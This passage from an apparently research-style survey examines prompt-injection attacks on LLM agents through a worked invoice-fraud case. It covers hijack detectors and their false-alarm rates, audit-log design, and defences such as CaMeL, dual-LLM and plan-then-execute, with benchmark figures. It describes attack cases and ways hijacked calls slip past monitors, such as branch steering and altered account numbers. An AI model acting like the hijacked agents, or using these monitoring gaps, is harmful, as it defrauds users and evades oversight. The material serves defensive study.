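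Even the good results are upper limits, because Liu used fixed attacks and set the threshold on the test data. A firm with the wrong detector could therefore miss nearly all of the attacker's text, which weakens any claim that later stages are harder to see. Forged data is even harder to detect, since the injection filter Choi and colleagues tested flagged none of it.

### Valid calls and valid credentials

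The second and third premises are mostly true. Hirschberg (2026), in *Prompt Injection Through Tool Output Is Two Events (Your Screens Read One)*, explains how they combine. One check finds ordinary content in a tool's output, and another finds an authorised operation in the next call. Both results may be correct, because the attack lies in the relation between the output and the call.

But a valid call can still look unusual. Hirschberg, ARMO's chief technology officer, argues that a successful injection produces a call with no precedent in the agent's history, such as a payment to a new account. Checking for such calls would catch the £1,240 payment to the attacker's account. It would also flag the first payment to every newly approved supplier, and it would miss the £460 the assistant sent to Brightwell Cleaning during the dispute, because the firm had paid that account many times.

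How ambiguous a call looks depends partly on how much of it the detector reads. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector that checked only the order of an agent's operations. The researchers ran it on 4,360 harmless sessions in which an agent could recall notes from memory and send its team a status email. The detector raised an alarm whenever the agent recalled something and then sent an email. Data theft through memory follows the same sequence and differs only in the recipient's address, which the detector ignored by design.

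Logins are more ambiguous than tool calls, because even a delegated credential looks the same to the bank whether or not the agent has been hijacked. The tool call at least contains an account number that someone can compare with the supplier register.

### Linking a call to its cause

The fourth premise is well supported. Nian, Yuan and colleagues write in *Auditable Agents* (2026) that a trace records what each step did but not what it relied on. *AgentTrails* (2026) likewise finds that an ordinary chronological log does not show which tool calls depended on which earlier results, although the paper's software can infer some of these dependencies.

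Part of the problem is that the records are split between different software. According to *AgentLoupe* (2026), tools built into the agent's software record prompts and declared tool calls, while tools in the operating system record events such as a program opening a file. Suppose a coding agent calls a tool that runs a script, and the script changes the computer's scheduled jobs. The agent's software may log only that the script ran, and the operating system may log the change but not the request that led to it. *AgentLoupe* notes that whether such a change is harmless or malicious depends on that request.

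Investigators could try to match the two logs by time, but two agents may be working at once. Wong (2026), in *ExecWeave*, warns that a false attribution can do more damage than an admitted gap, because investigators may blame one agent for what another did.

Some evidence also contradicts the premise. *AgentTracer* (2026) describes a system that rebuilds attacks from saved logs. On 300 logs from each of two benchmarks, the system detected an average of 97.34% of the injections and identified the correct entry point 94.17% of the time. It relies on the agent's written reasoning to connect one step with the next, so a firm that doesn't save this reasoning would lose much of the benefit. Some of the system's errors arose because agents also depart from users' requests without any attack.

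A more basic obstacle is that a log may refer to records that nobody can identify afterwards. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 64 actions from saved runs of AgentDojo's banking agents, which had been told to cite their inputs by short identifiers such as "in-3". The researchers gave language models the logs, with and without a table matching identifiers to records, and asked which record each citation referred to.

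Twenty-eight of the cases were unanswerable without the table, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still named a source in 26 of them. It was right in 22, but these were guesses because the evidence it had didn't support any answer. With the table, it gave a supported answer in 24 of the 28 cases. A simple program that matched text and looked up identifiers handled all 64 cases correctly with and without the table, and reported insufficient evidence where the table was missing. A firm can therefore avoid many unlinked actions by saving one small table, and shouldn't trust a fluent account of an attack from a model that didn't have it.

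### The change inside the model

The four premises concern how incoming text compares with outgoing calls, not what happens between them. When an agent adopts an attacker's goal, the change occurs in the model's activations. Researchers have trained role probes to read some of these activations, but only on models whose internals they could access. A firm that rents a closed model can save only the incoming text, the outgoing call and perhaps some written reasoning in between.

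The change of intent is therefore the only stage that ordinary logs don't record. Rozen's scheme reflects this, because every sign it lists for stage 3, intent hijack, is a tool call. The later stages are easier to observe, with a few exceptions such as ShadowLeak, where the agent sent its request from OpenAI's servers.

### Evidence that hijacked calls stand out

ARMO, the company that lists what other tools miss, also gives the best reason to doubt that the tool-call and identity stages are the hardest to see. Rozen says that stages 3 and 4 produce the strongest early signals if the defender has a baseline of the agent's normal behaviour. His example is an agent that normally looks up customers and writes summaries, then suddenly starts listing files. ARMO sells software that builds such baselines, so its claim needs outside support.

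*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tests AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta. AlignmentCheck uses a language model to compare each new action with the user's request and the agent's earlier actions, then judge whether the action serves an aim other than the user's. The monitor never reads tool outputs, so it has no access to the attacker's text.

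Abbasi and colleagues ran the monitor on recorded AgentDojo sessions, of which 2,294 had been hijacked and 392 involved no attack. They measured how often it gave a randomly chosen hijacked session a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. The rate was 0.930 using Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 using Claude Sonnet 5.5, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Hijacked calls must therefore look different from ordinary ones.

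Tool calls were also a more reliable sign of hijacking than text. A classifier that read the full text of each session scored 0.996 after training on other AgentDojo tasks. But five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6% of the hijacked sessions and in none of the clean ones, so the classifier had mostly learned those phrases. When the researchers trained it on a different benchmark, its score on AgentDojo fell to 0.520.

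These results probably overstate how well the monitor works. Meta had already evaluated it on AgentDojo, and most of AgentDojo's attacks call for an action the user never requested. A payment that differs from the right one only in its account number would be harder to notice. The refund attack that Liu and colleagues studied was harder still to notice, because the agent checked the order and the payee against genuine records before sending the money. Those researchers labelled which actions advanced an attack by using a matching harmless run and evidence of what happened afterwards, neither of which is available to a reviewer that must decide before the action takes effect.

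### Base rates

A detector can separate hijacked calls from normal ones quite well and still produce mostly false alarms, because normal calls are so much more common. Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 calls a day, of which 10 are hijacked. A detector that catches 90% of hijacked calls and wrongly flags 1% of the others will produce 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones.

The share of alerts that are true, called precision, is

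precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of calls that are hijacked, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Here π is 0.0001, which gives a precision of about 0.9%. At five minutes per alert, checking them all would take 84 hours of work a day.

The table compares this with other ways of using detectors of the same quality. The session rows assume that each session has 20 calls, which makes 5,000 sessions a day, and that each of the ten hijacked calls falls in a different session.

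| When the system raises an alert | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector flags a call | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Two independent detectors both flag a call | 8.1 | 10 | 45% |
| Two detectors both flag a call, but they share 20% of their false alarms | 8.1 | 200 | 4% |
| A detector flags any call in a session | 9.2 | 910 | 1% |
| A detector that judges whole sessions flags one | 9 | 50 | 15% |

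Requiring two signals helps so much because an independent second detector would wrongly flag only 1% of the first detector's false alarms. But real detectors often make the same mistakes. When the invoice firm approves a new supplier, one detector may flag the harmless payment because the account is new, and another because the account number appears in an email. If the second detector wrongly flagged 20% of the first detector's false alarms, the pair would produce 200 false alerts a day instead of 10.

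The detectors may also miss the same attacks. The number of true alerts wouldn't necessarily fall, and could be as high as 9 if both detectors missed the same call. But an attacker who found one kind of call that both accepted could use it repeatedly.

Judging whole sessions makes an alert more likely to be real, because in this case 0.2% of sessions are hijacked, compared with 0.01% of calls. This requires a detector that wrongly flags only 1% of sessions. If the company instead flagged any session containing a suspicious call, a clean session of 20 calls would have about an 18% chance of a false alarm. If all ten hijacked calls belonged to one session, there would be only one attack to find among the same 50 false alerts. Waiting until a session ends to judge it also means that the money has already gone.

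A false-alarm rate of 1% per call is realistic for a good detector. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, software that checks each call before it runs. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, 100,000 calls a day would produce about 1,200 false alarms.

The 1% in the table is harder to judge for whole sessions. In tests by Abbasi and colleagues, two detectors that read the full text of each session wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of harmless ones, but mainly because the benchmark used different templates for harmless and hijacked sessions. A simple statistical model that didn't read the text caught 77.1% of hijacked sessions and wrongly flagged 19.2% of harmless ones. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, 7.6% of the model's alerts would be correct, and if 0.1% were hijacked, only 0.4% would be.

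Precision also depends on the kind of harmless work in the sessions. At the 2% attack rate, the same model's precision was 11.7% when all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when all of them were difficult cases. With Sonnet 5.5, AlignmentCheck's own rule for raising an alert had a precision of 32% on AgentDojo and 5.4% on another benchmark. A company can't know what precision it will get until it has tried the detector on its own agents.

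### Baseline drift

A baseline becomes less accurate as an agent's work changes. The invoice firm might add a tool for issuing refunds, take on new suppliers or start paying in another currency. Each change makes harmless calls look unusual, so false alarms increase until someone updates the baseline.

Abbasi and colleagues measured something close to this by hiding tool names from detectors trained on them. Their statistical model wrongly flagged 19.2% of harmless sessions when every tool was familiar and 65.7% when every tool was unfamiliar. The rate for a more complex model, which processed the sequence of calls, rose from 4.5% to 73.7%, and the model lost its advantage over the simpler one when about half the calls used unfamiliar tools. Training the complex model with some tool names randomly hidden kept its false alarm rate between 5.3% and 7.0%.

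Rozen recommends watching an agent for days or weeks before turning on alerts, then updating the baseline continuously. To avoid learning an attacker's behaviour as normal, ARMO's approach checks whether a change coincides with an event such as a software update, and treats a new pattern as suspicious if it doesn't.

This clue is useful, but it can lead to both false alarms and missed attacks. The assistant's payments change without a software update when the firm adds a supplier or the bookkeeper starts asking for something different. If a company rents its model, the agent may also behave differently after the provider changes the model, with no event in the company's own systems. A hijacked call made just after a genuine update may look like part of the change. The supplier register would be a better reference for payments, because the firm already has to keep it up to date.

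### What a log needs to contain

Several recent proposals agree on most of what an agent's log should contain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including how retrieved information influenced decisions. When several agents work together, it makes the operator of the software that coordinates them responsible for keeping their records consistent. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) adds that the log should connect each tool's output to the later steps that used it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) says the record should also establish whether a person approved an action.

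For the invoice fraud, the fields might contain the following. The firm uses a delegated credential, and the attacker's email gives a false bank account for Harlow Paper.

| Field | Entry | What nobody could establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 10:41:10, from the bookkeeper: pay this week's approved invoices | Whether the user chose the account |
| Sources read | Record 1, approved list: HP-2107, £1,240.00. Records 2–4, three emails: record 3 gives an account ending 7306. Record 5, supplier register: Harlow Paper's account ends 2815 | Where the account number came from |
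| Call | 10:42:07, pay_invoice, with a request identifier that the bank also stores | Which tool call led to the bank's entry |
| Arguments | HP-2107; 1240.00; account ending 7306 | Which detail was wrong |
| User and agent | The bookkeeper; invoice-assistant | Whether a person or the agent made the payment |
| Approval | None requested | Whether anyone checked the account |
| Result | Payment confirmed | Whether the money left |

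Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a certain field and no relevant entry includes it, the log can't show whether anyone broke the rule, however many other events it contains. Suppose the firm requires the bookkeeper to approve the first payment to any new account. The entry "none requested" in the log's approval field proves a violation. Without that field, an investigator couldn't tell a missing approval from an unrecorded one.

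Storing full emails and files creates a privacy problem. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) suggests storing hashes instead, which are short fingerprints computed from the content. A hash can prove that an email in the mailbox is the one the assistant read. But if someone has since deleted the email, the firm can't recover the account number it contained from the hash, so it would need to keep the original somewhere for as long as it might have to investigate.

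The firm also has to protect the log from changes. Nian and colleagues rank protection from weakest to strongest: none, logs that allow only additions, entries that each include a hash of the one before, and digital signatures that an outsider can check. Aegis signs and links its entries, and its checks and record-keeping together add a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. A signature shows that nobody has altered an entry since the harness wrote it, but not that the harness recorded everything.

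### Reconstructing the invoice fraud

These fields let an investigator put the events in order. At 10:41:10 the bookkeeper asked the assistant to pay the week's approved invoices, without naming an account. The assistant searched the approved list, which gave the invoice number and amount for Harlow Paper. It then read three emails, one of which contained an account number ending in 7306. It searched the supplier register and received the genuine account number, ending in 2815. At 10:42:07 it called pay_invoice with the right invoice, the right amount and the account number from the email. The harness sent the payment under the bookkeeper's delegated authority without anyone approving it, and the bank confirmed it.

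The investigator would probably trace this backwards from Harlow Paper's complaint that nobody had paid. The shared identifier links the bank's entry to the tool call. The next steps follow the questions that Yun and colleagues used. The account ending 7306 isn't in the bookkeeper's request, and of the records the assistant read before the call, only record 3 contains it. If the harness also saved the assistant's citations, they may list record 3 as the source. A search for exact text could miss an account number written with spaces in the email, so the investigator should remove the formatting first.

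Finding the number in the email doesn't show whether the assistant obeyed an instruction or believed a forged fact. Yun and colleagues caution that even a citation records what the agent stated, not what caused its choice. Reading the assistant's saved reasoning or rerunning the task with a neutral version of the email may help.

An investigator could use the same fields to explain the £460 payment to Brightwell Cleaning, which looked normal in the bank's records. The harness's log would show a request to list invoices, followed by a payment that nobody had asked for. But suppose the bookkeeper had asked the assistant to pay every undisputed invoice, and Brightwell's email claimed that the dispute was over. The log would then link the payment to the email and the email to Brightwell, but the investigator would still have to ask the bookkeeper whether the claim was true.

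## Designs that limit what a hijacked agent can do

The firm can use a log to explain the £1,240 payment only after the money has gone. To prevent the payment, it can decide, before the assistant reads any outside text, which actions the assistant may take, or it can have ordinary software refuse improper calls regardless of the model's output. Neither approach depends on detecting the attack.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, argue that once an agent has read untrusted content, that content must have no way to trigger a harmful action. Even the agent's answer can do harm, because a link in it can carry private data. An agent restricted this way can no longer take on arbitrary tasks. In the strictest of their six designs, the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results. Such an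 assistant would be safe from instructions in an attacker's email but unable to check an invoice.

### Plan-then-execute

In this design, the agent turns the user's request into a fixed list of tool calls before it reads anything else, and the harness runs only those calls. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. The plan is to read the calendar and then email the boss, with the body to be filled in from the calendar. Text planted in a calendar entry can't add a call or change the recipient, but it can change the body. PlanGuard makes a similar list but uses it only to check an agent that still chooses its own calls.

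For the invoice run, the plan would search the approved list, read the mail, search the supplier register, pay each approved invoice and email the bookkeeper. It names the bookkeeper as the only email recipient, so an attacker's email can't get the register sent to an outsider. But the planner hasn't seen the register, so it has to leave the account numbers blank. The model fills them in later, with the attacker's email in its prompt, so the payment to the account ending 7306 can still go through.

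The protection can also fail between turns. Brodt and colleagues point out that planted text can remain in the conversation and affect the agent when it plans again after a later message from the user. The calendar invitation worked this way, taking effect when the user said thanks. To prevent this, the harness has to keep earlier tool results away from the planner, but then the planner can't easily handle a follow-up such as "now pay the second one".

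### The two-model design

Willison proposed a stricter separation in 2023, usually called the dual LLM pattern. A privileged model plans and calls tools without reading outside content, which goes instead to a quarantined model that has no tools. The harness stores the quarantined model's answers under names such as $ACCOUNT. The privileged model can then request a payment to $ACCOUNT, and the harness inserts the account number when it makes the call, so the number never enters the privileged model's context.

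Whether the altered account number gets through depends on the plan. If the quarantined model has to find Harlow Paper's account in the register alone, the attacker's email doesn't affect the answer. A forged register entry in the email can't replace the real search either, because the plan already includes that search. But if the quarantined model receives the emails and the register together, it may return the attacker's account. The design doesn't force the privileged model to write the safer plan.

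*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis, finds that an injection against this design can't add a tool call and can only make an answer wrong. A wrong answer can still leak data. In one of the paper's examples, the quarantined model quotes private notes in a reply, which the plan then sends. The same could happen with the invoice assistant if the bookkeeper asked it to answer a supplier's question using the register. An attacker posing as the supplier could receive every supplier's bank details, because sending a reply was a legitimate step in the plan.

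### How CaMeL uses labels

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps the two models and adds a check on the data. The privileged model writes its plan as a Python program. An interpreter, which is software that runs the program step by step, records where each value came from and who may read it. In the invoice run, this could work as follows:

1. The program searches the supplier register. The interpreter labels the result with its source and lists the firm's staff as its only permitted readers.
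2. The program reads the mail, and the interpreter labels each email as outside content.
3. When the program computes a new value from old ones, the interpreter works out a label for it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy written by the firm examines the labels on the arguments, and the interpreter makes the call only if the policy allows it.

If the program computes z from x and y, the label of z follows two rules:

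sources(z) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y)

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

So z has every source of x and y, and only people who may read both x and y may read z. Suppose the quarantined model reads the register and an email, then returns an account number. The interpreter labels the number as coming from both, whichever one the model used. A policy that accepts only accounts from the register will refuse the payment, even if the number is right.

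A second policy could require that every recipient of an email be allowed to read its contents. This would stop the reply containing the suppliers' bank details. The table compares CaMeL, with both policies in place, to the simpler designs.

| What the attacker's email attempts | Plan-then-execute | Two models | CaMeL with both policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| To have the register sent to an outsider during the payment run | Blocked, if the plan names the recipient | Blocked, if the plan names the recipient | Blocked |
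| To have the register included in a reply the bookkeeper requested | Goes through | Goes through | Blocked |
| To change Harlow Paper's account number | Goes through | Blocked only if the plan takes the number from the register alone | Blocked |
| To have Brightwell's disputed invoice paid by claiming the dispute is over | Goes through | Goes through | Goes through, unless a policy also rejects payments that depended on an email |

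In the last row, every argument of the payment is correct and comes from the firm's own records. The email affects only the decision to pay. A policy that rejected such payments would also reject them when a supplier truthfully reported that a dispute had ended.

CaMeL tracks how data affects decisions, but *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes gaps in this tracking. CaMeL updates a variable's label only on the branch the program takes. If a program changes a flag only when an account balance is low, the flag keeps its public label when the balance is high, even though its unchanged value reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL also restarts failed programs from outside the software that tracks labels, so an attacker who can cause repeated failures may learn a secret one bit at a time.

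### Security and completed tasks on AgentDojo

Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with its policies on and off. With the policies off, CaMeL still keeps the two models apart.

| Policies | Model | Harmless tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| Off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| On | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
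| On | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

The attack totals differ because some runs did not finish. With so few tasks, the margin of error on each completion rate is more than 20 percentage points either way. Even so, the policies reduced the number of tasks each model completed by almost half, and the attacks they were meant to prevent rarely succeeded without them.

The attacks rarely succeeded partly because most of them needed a tool call that the user's task would not normally include. This was true of 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, and a fixed plan should stop those. In the other 47, as with the altered account number, the plan already contains a call the attacker can use. Two of the 97 succeeded when the policies were off. The user had asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, and the privileged model had written a program with a branch for every tool,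 so the file's contents determined which tools ran.

Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, quote a completion rate of 67% for CaMeL on AgentDojo, but give no rate without the defence. Reported losses in utility vary widely among other systems that track labels. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) reports a "modest loss in utility" for FIDES, which plans one call at a time and hides untrusted results from the planner. In Choi's tests, an agent completed fewer than half as many tasks under a strict system of this kind. Much of the loss seems to come from how strict the policies are. These systems also slow agents down, and *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) considers existing ones too slow for agents that must respond quickly.

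Garby and colleagues tried to recover the lost tasks with an agent called Randori. Its planner may write explicit exceptions, called endorsements, into the program to let particular untrusted data reach a sensitive tool. It writes them before reading any outside data, and an auditor can find them in the code. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of harmless tasks. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. The researchers also used proof-checking software to prove that their interpreter tracks labels correctly.

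In both successful attacks, the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. A label showing that a bill came from outside the firm doesn't establish whether the firm owes the money. Without endorsements, Randori blocked this attack, but its completion rate fell from 75.0% to 62.5% with one model and from 64.6% to 54.2% with another. According to Garby and colleagues, CaMeL's developers treat the same case as outside their threat model.

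### Successors for several agents and for computer use

When one CaMeL agent gives work to another, the separation between instructions and data can fail. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked a group of three agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. An instruction planted in the applicant database told the agents to also email the data to an outsider. The first two agents kept to their plans, but the coordinating agent included the summary, with the planted instruction in it, in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and wrote a plan that included the email.

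Peters-Gill and colleagues' remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. The interpreter blocks any instruction to another agent that depends on a tool's output, so that output has to be passed as a variable that the receiving planner never reads. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time across five models without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL alone, and 0% with multi-CaMeL. The researchers set no data policies, so the 0% result is evidence that the attacks could not add actions, but not that labels would catch an altered account number.

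The averages also combine very different results for individual models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that GPT-5.5 might still be vulnerable to stronger attacks that adapt to it.

On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average and 0.85 points for the two strongest models. Most failures occurred because the need for another step became clear only from a tool's result, and by then the program could no longer change. In others, an agent asked for data on one machine or period, received data on a different one, and carried on.

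Computer use makes advance planning even harder, because the planner must anticipate what will be on the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write branches for many possible screens. The planner's programs averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five in AgentDojo. The agent kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models without this restriction.

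It also remained open to what Foerster and colleagues call branch steering, in which false information leads the agent down a branch already in its plan. For example, a plan may include closing any cookie notice, so an advertisement that imitates one can get the agent to click through to the attacker's site. Policies against this are hard to write because a click at certain coordinates could mean anything. Brightwell's false claim about the dispute works the same way, by leading the agent down a branch that the bookkeeper's request created.

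### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a test that doesn't require a special interpreter. It considers whether an agent can

- process untrustworthy input,
- access private data or sensitive systems, or
- change something or communicate externally.

Meta advises that, until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a single session. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as human approval. The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta but covers more than data theft, because its third property includes any change the agent makes, such as a payment.

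The invoice assistant has all three properties. The firm could let it read only mail from known suppliers, but an attacker might have broken into a supplier's account. Without access to the register and the bank, the assistant couldn't do its job. The remaining option is to have a person approve each payment and each email sent outside the firm.

The invoice firm could also split the work between sessions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a design in which a separate model reads each document and may return only a yes or no. One model per email could check whether the email bills for HP-2107 at £1,240.00. A second session, which never reads the mail, could then make the payments from the approved list and the register. The yes or no is still untrusted input, so the design doesn't strictly satisfy Meta's rule. But an attacker could use it only to hold back a payment or release one the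 firm had already approved. If the first session returned a written summary instead, it could carry the attacker's words into the second, as happened between Peters-Gill's agents.

Since the rule counts properties within a session, saved memories can get around it. Meta doesn't present the rule as sufficient, and warns that a user may approve a request blindly and that the rule doesn't prevent less serious results such as false answers. Meta also expects difficulty with background agents, because waiting for a person would defeat their purpose.

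### Least privilege, isolation and outgoing connections

Least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions each task needs, limits an attacker's reconnaissance, lateral movement and final actions. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but renewing a contract is not part of processing invoices. Allowing the agent to pay only invoices on the approved list would stop the renewal, whereas a spending limit would not.

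Limiting an agent's permissions requires someone to define them for each task, and a legitimate task that needs more permissions has to stop. Narrow permissions can also allow harm when combined. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an assistant that can only find and move files could still be led to find sensitive ones and copy them to a public network drive.

Isolated execution puts the agent's code or browser in a sandbox, away from the user's other files and logins. This mainly reduces lateral movement on the same device, and it contains malware such as the malware Rehberger installed through Devin. Meta suggests running a research agent in a browser with none of the user's sessions loaded. Comet's agent couldn't have opened the user's Gmail from such a browser, but it also couldn't have done legitimate tasks that required a login.

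A sandbox doesn't control how an agent uses its permitted tools. Tallam and Miller note that if a sandbox permits email, injected text can still make the agent email data out. A hijacked agent that calls pay_invoice would likewise pay the attacker, even from a sandbox with no flaws. OpenAI also warns that having a harness doesn't by itself isolate anything.

Limiting an agent's outgoing connections reduces data theft, and also reduces remote control when the agent has to fetch new commands from the attacker's server. A firm can block every destination it hasn't approved. Meta proposes a looser rule for a travel assistant that has to search the web. The assistant may open only addresses returned by trusted sources, not ones it composed itself. This stops the assistant from leaking private data in an address, but it also blocks some useful pages.

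These limits fail when an approved destination can pass data on, as in the EchoLeak and Salesforce cases. They also do nothing about the £1,240, because the assistant has to contact the bank every week.

### Checks by the receiving service

The service that carries out an action can check the request against its own records. OpenAI recommends placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, so that payment systems enforce payment limits and code repositories block unsafe changes. These checks run at the last stage of an attack and work the same way whether the model followed an instruction, relied on a forged record or made a mistake.

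The bank doesn't have the firm's supplier register, so the firm would have to run its own payment software between the assistant and the bank. That software could accept only an invoice number from the assistant. It would look up the amount in the approved list and the account in the register, so the model would never supply an account number. Any bank details the attacker's email gave for Harlow Paper would then have no effect on the payment.

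This causes little inconvenience in ordinary weeks, but payments to a new supplier have to wait until someone adds the account. The check also relies on the register being correct. If an attacker persuades an employee to change Harlow Paper's entry, or if another agent can edit the register after reading email, the software will pay the wrong account every time. It would also approve the £460 for Brightwell Cleaning unless someone had recorded the dispute in the approved list.

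### User confirmation

A person who approves each important action can also stop an attack at its last stage, including in cases that software can't settle. The bookkeeper knows about the dispute with Brightwell even if no file mentions it. Whether approval works depends heavily on what the bookkeeper sees. Here are two possible requests for the altered payment:

| Who writes the request | What the bookkeeper sees |
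|---|---|
| The model | Pay approved invoice HP-2107 from Harlow Paper, £1,240.00? |
| The payment software | Pay £1,240.00 to the account ending 7306? This number came from an email. The register gives an account ending 2815 for Harlow Paper. |

The first request is accurate but omits the only detail that matters. The coding agents that Choi and colleagues attacked had a similar problem, because they based their explanations on forged facts. OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the resource it affects and its destination, not just the name of a familiar service. The second request also gives the number's source, which requires software that tracks where data came from.

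Some actions are hard for users to review however the software presents them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that a draft email can hide data in invisible characters, so even a careful user might approve a leak. They also expect review to be much harder by voice than on a desktop computer, and most users to understand little of computer commands.

Approval fatigue is the other weakness. Suppose the assistant makes 150 payments a month, three of them to accounts it has never paid before. If it asks about every payment, the bookkeeper will approve a long run of correct ones and may stop reading the requests. If it asks only about new accounts, the bookkeeper will get three questions a month, each with an obvious reason. But Brightwell's account isn't new, so the disputed payment would go through without a question.

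Tallam and Miller suggest three levels of control, in which the agent could read ordinary data freely, ask for a quick confirmation before changing the user's own files on the basis of untrusted data, and require stronger approval for payments or outgoing email. These levels are reasonable, though they did not test them with users. For the invoice firm, nearly everything that matters would need the stronger approval, so the bookkeeper would still review every payment.

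### Enforcement or trained robustness

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as both the agents and their defences depend on current language models. If they are right, better training and detection only lower the success rate of attacks. Nasr and colleagues' results on adaptive attackers support this view.

The main argument for training and monitoring is that people want general-purpose agents. Many requests can't be planned in advance, and few people will keep using an agent that completes only 37.5% of its banking tasks. OpenAI warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work can push people towards less governed tools. Anthropic's browser agent doesn't have to plan everything before it reads a page. With its safeguards on, Fable 5.1 resisted every attack in the company's September test, though nobody had designed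 those attacks to get past the safeguards.

Better models weaken the arguments both for and against CaMeL. In Peters-Gill's tests, the strongest models lost fewer tasks under CaMeL, so the loss of usefulness is less of an objection, but they also resisted nearly all the attacks without it, so there is less reason to accept any loss. Whether to use it depends on how much harm a rare failure would do and whether anyone can specify the permitted actions beforehand. Some failures are tolerable in a research assistant that reads public pages, and it needs the freedom to choose its next step based on what it finds. An assistant that pays invoices does much the same thing every week, so its permitted actions are easier to specify, and its mistakes cost money.

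Enforcement doesn't stop every attack, so the claim that only enforcement suffices is too strong if it implies otherwise. CaMeL's labels don't show whether a bill is genuine, and an agent following a fixed plan can still take the wrong branch. Brodt and colleagues argue for defences at every stage because injected text will sometimes get in. OpenAI says a reviewing model may flag an unclear case and recommend that a person look at it, but should never be the only protection against an action that must not happen automatically.

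OpenAI also suggests judging an agent by the worst thing it can complete before a person or another system has to make an independent decision. For the assistant as first described, that is a payment of any size to any account. If the payment software takes only an invoice number and looks up the rest, the worst an email can cause through pay_invoice is the payment of an approved sum to a supplier in the register, such as the £460 for Brightwell Cleaning.
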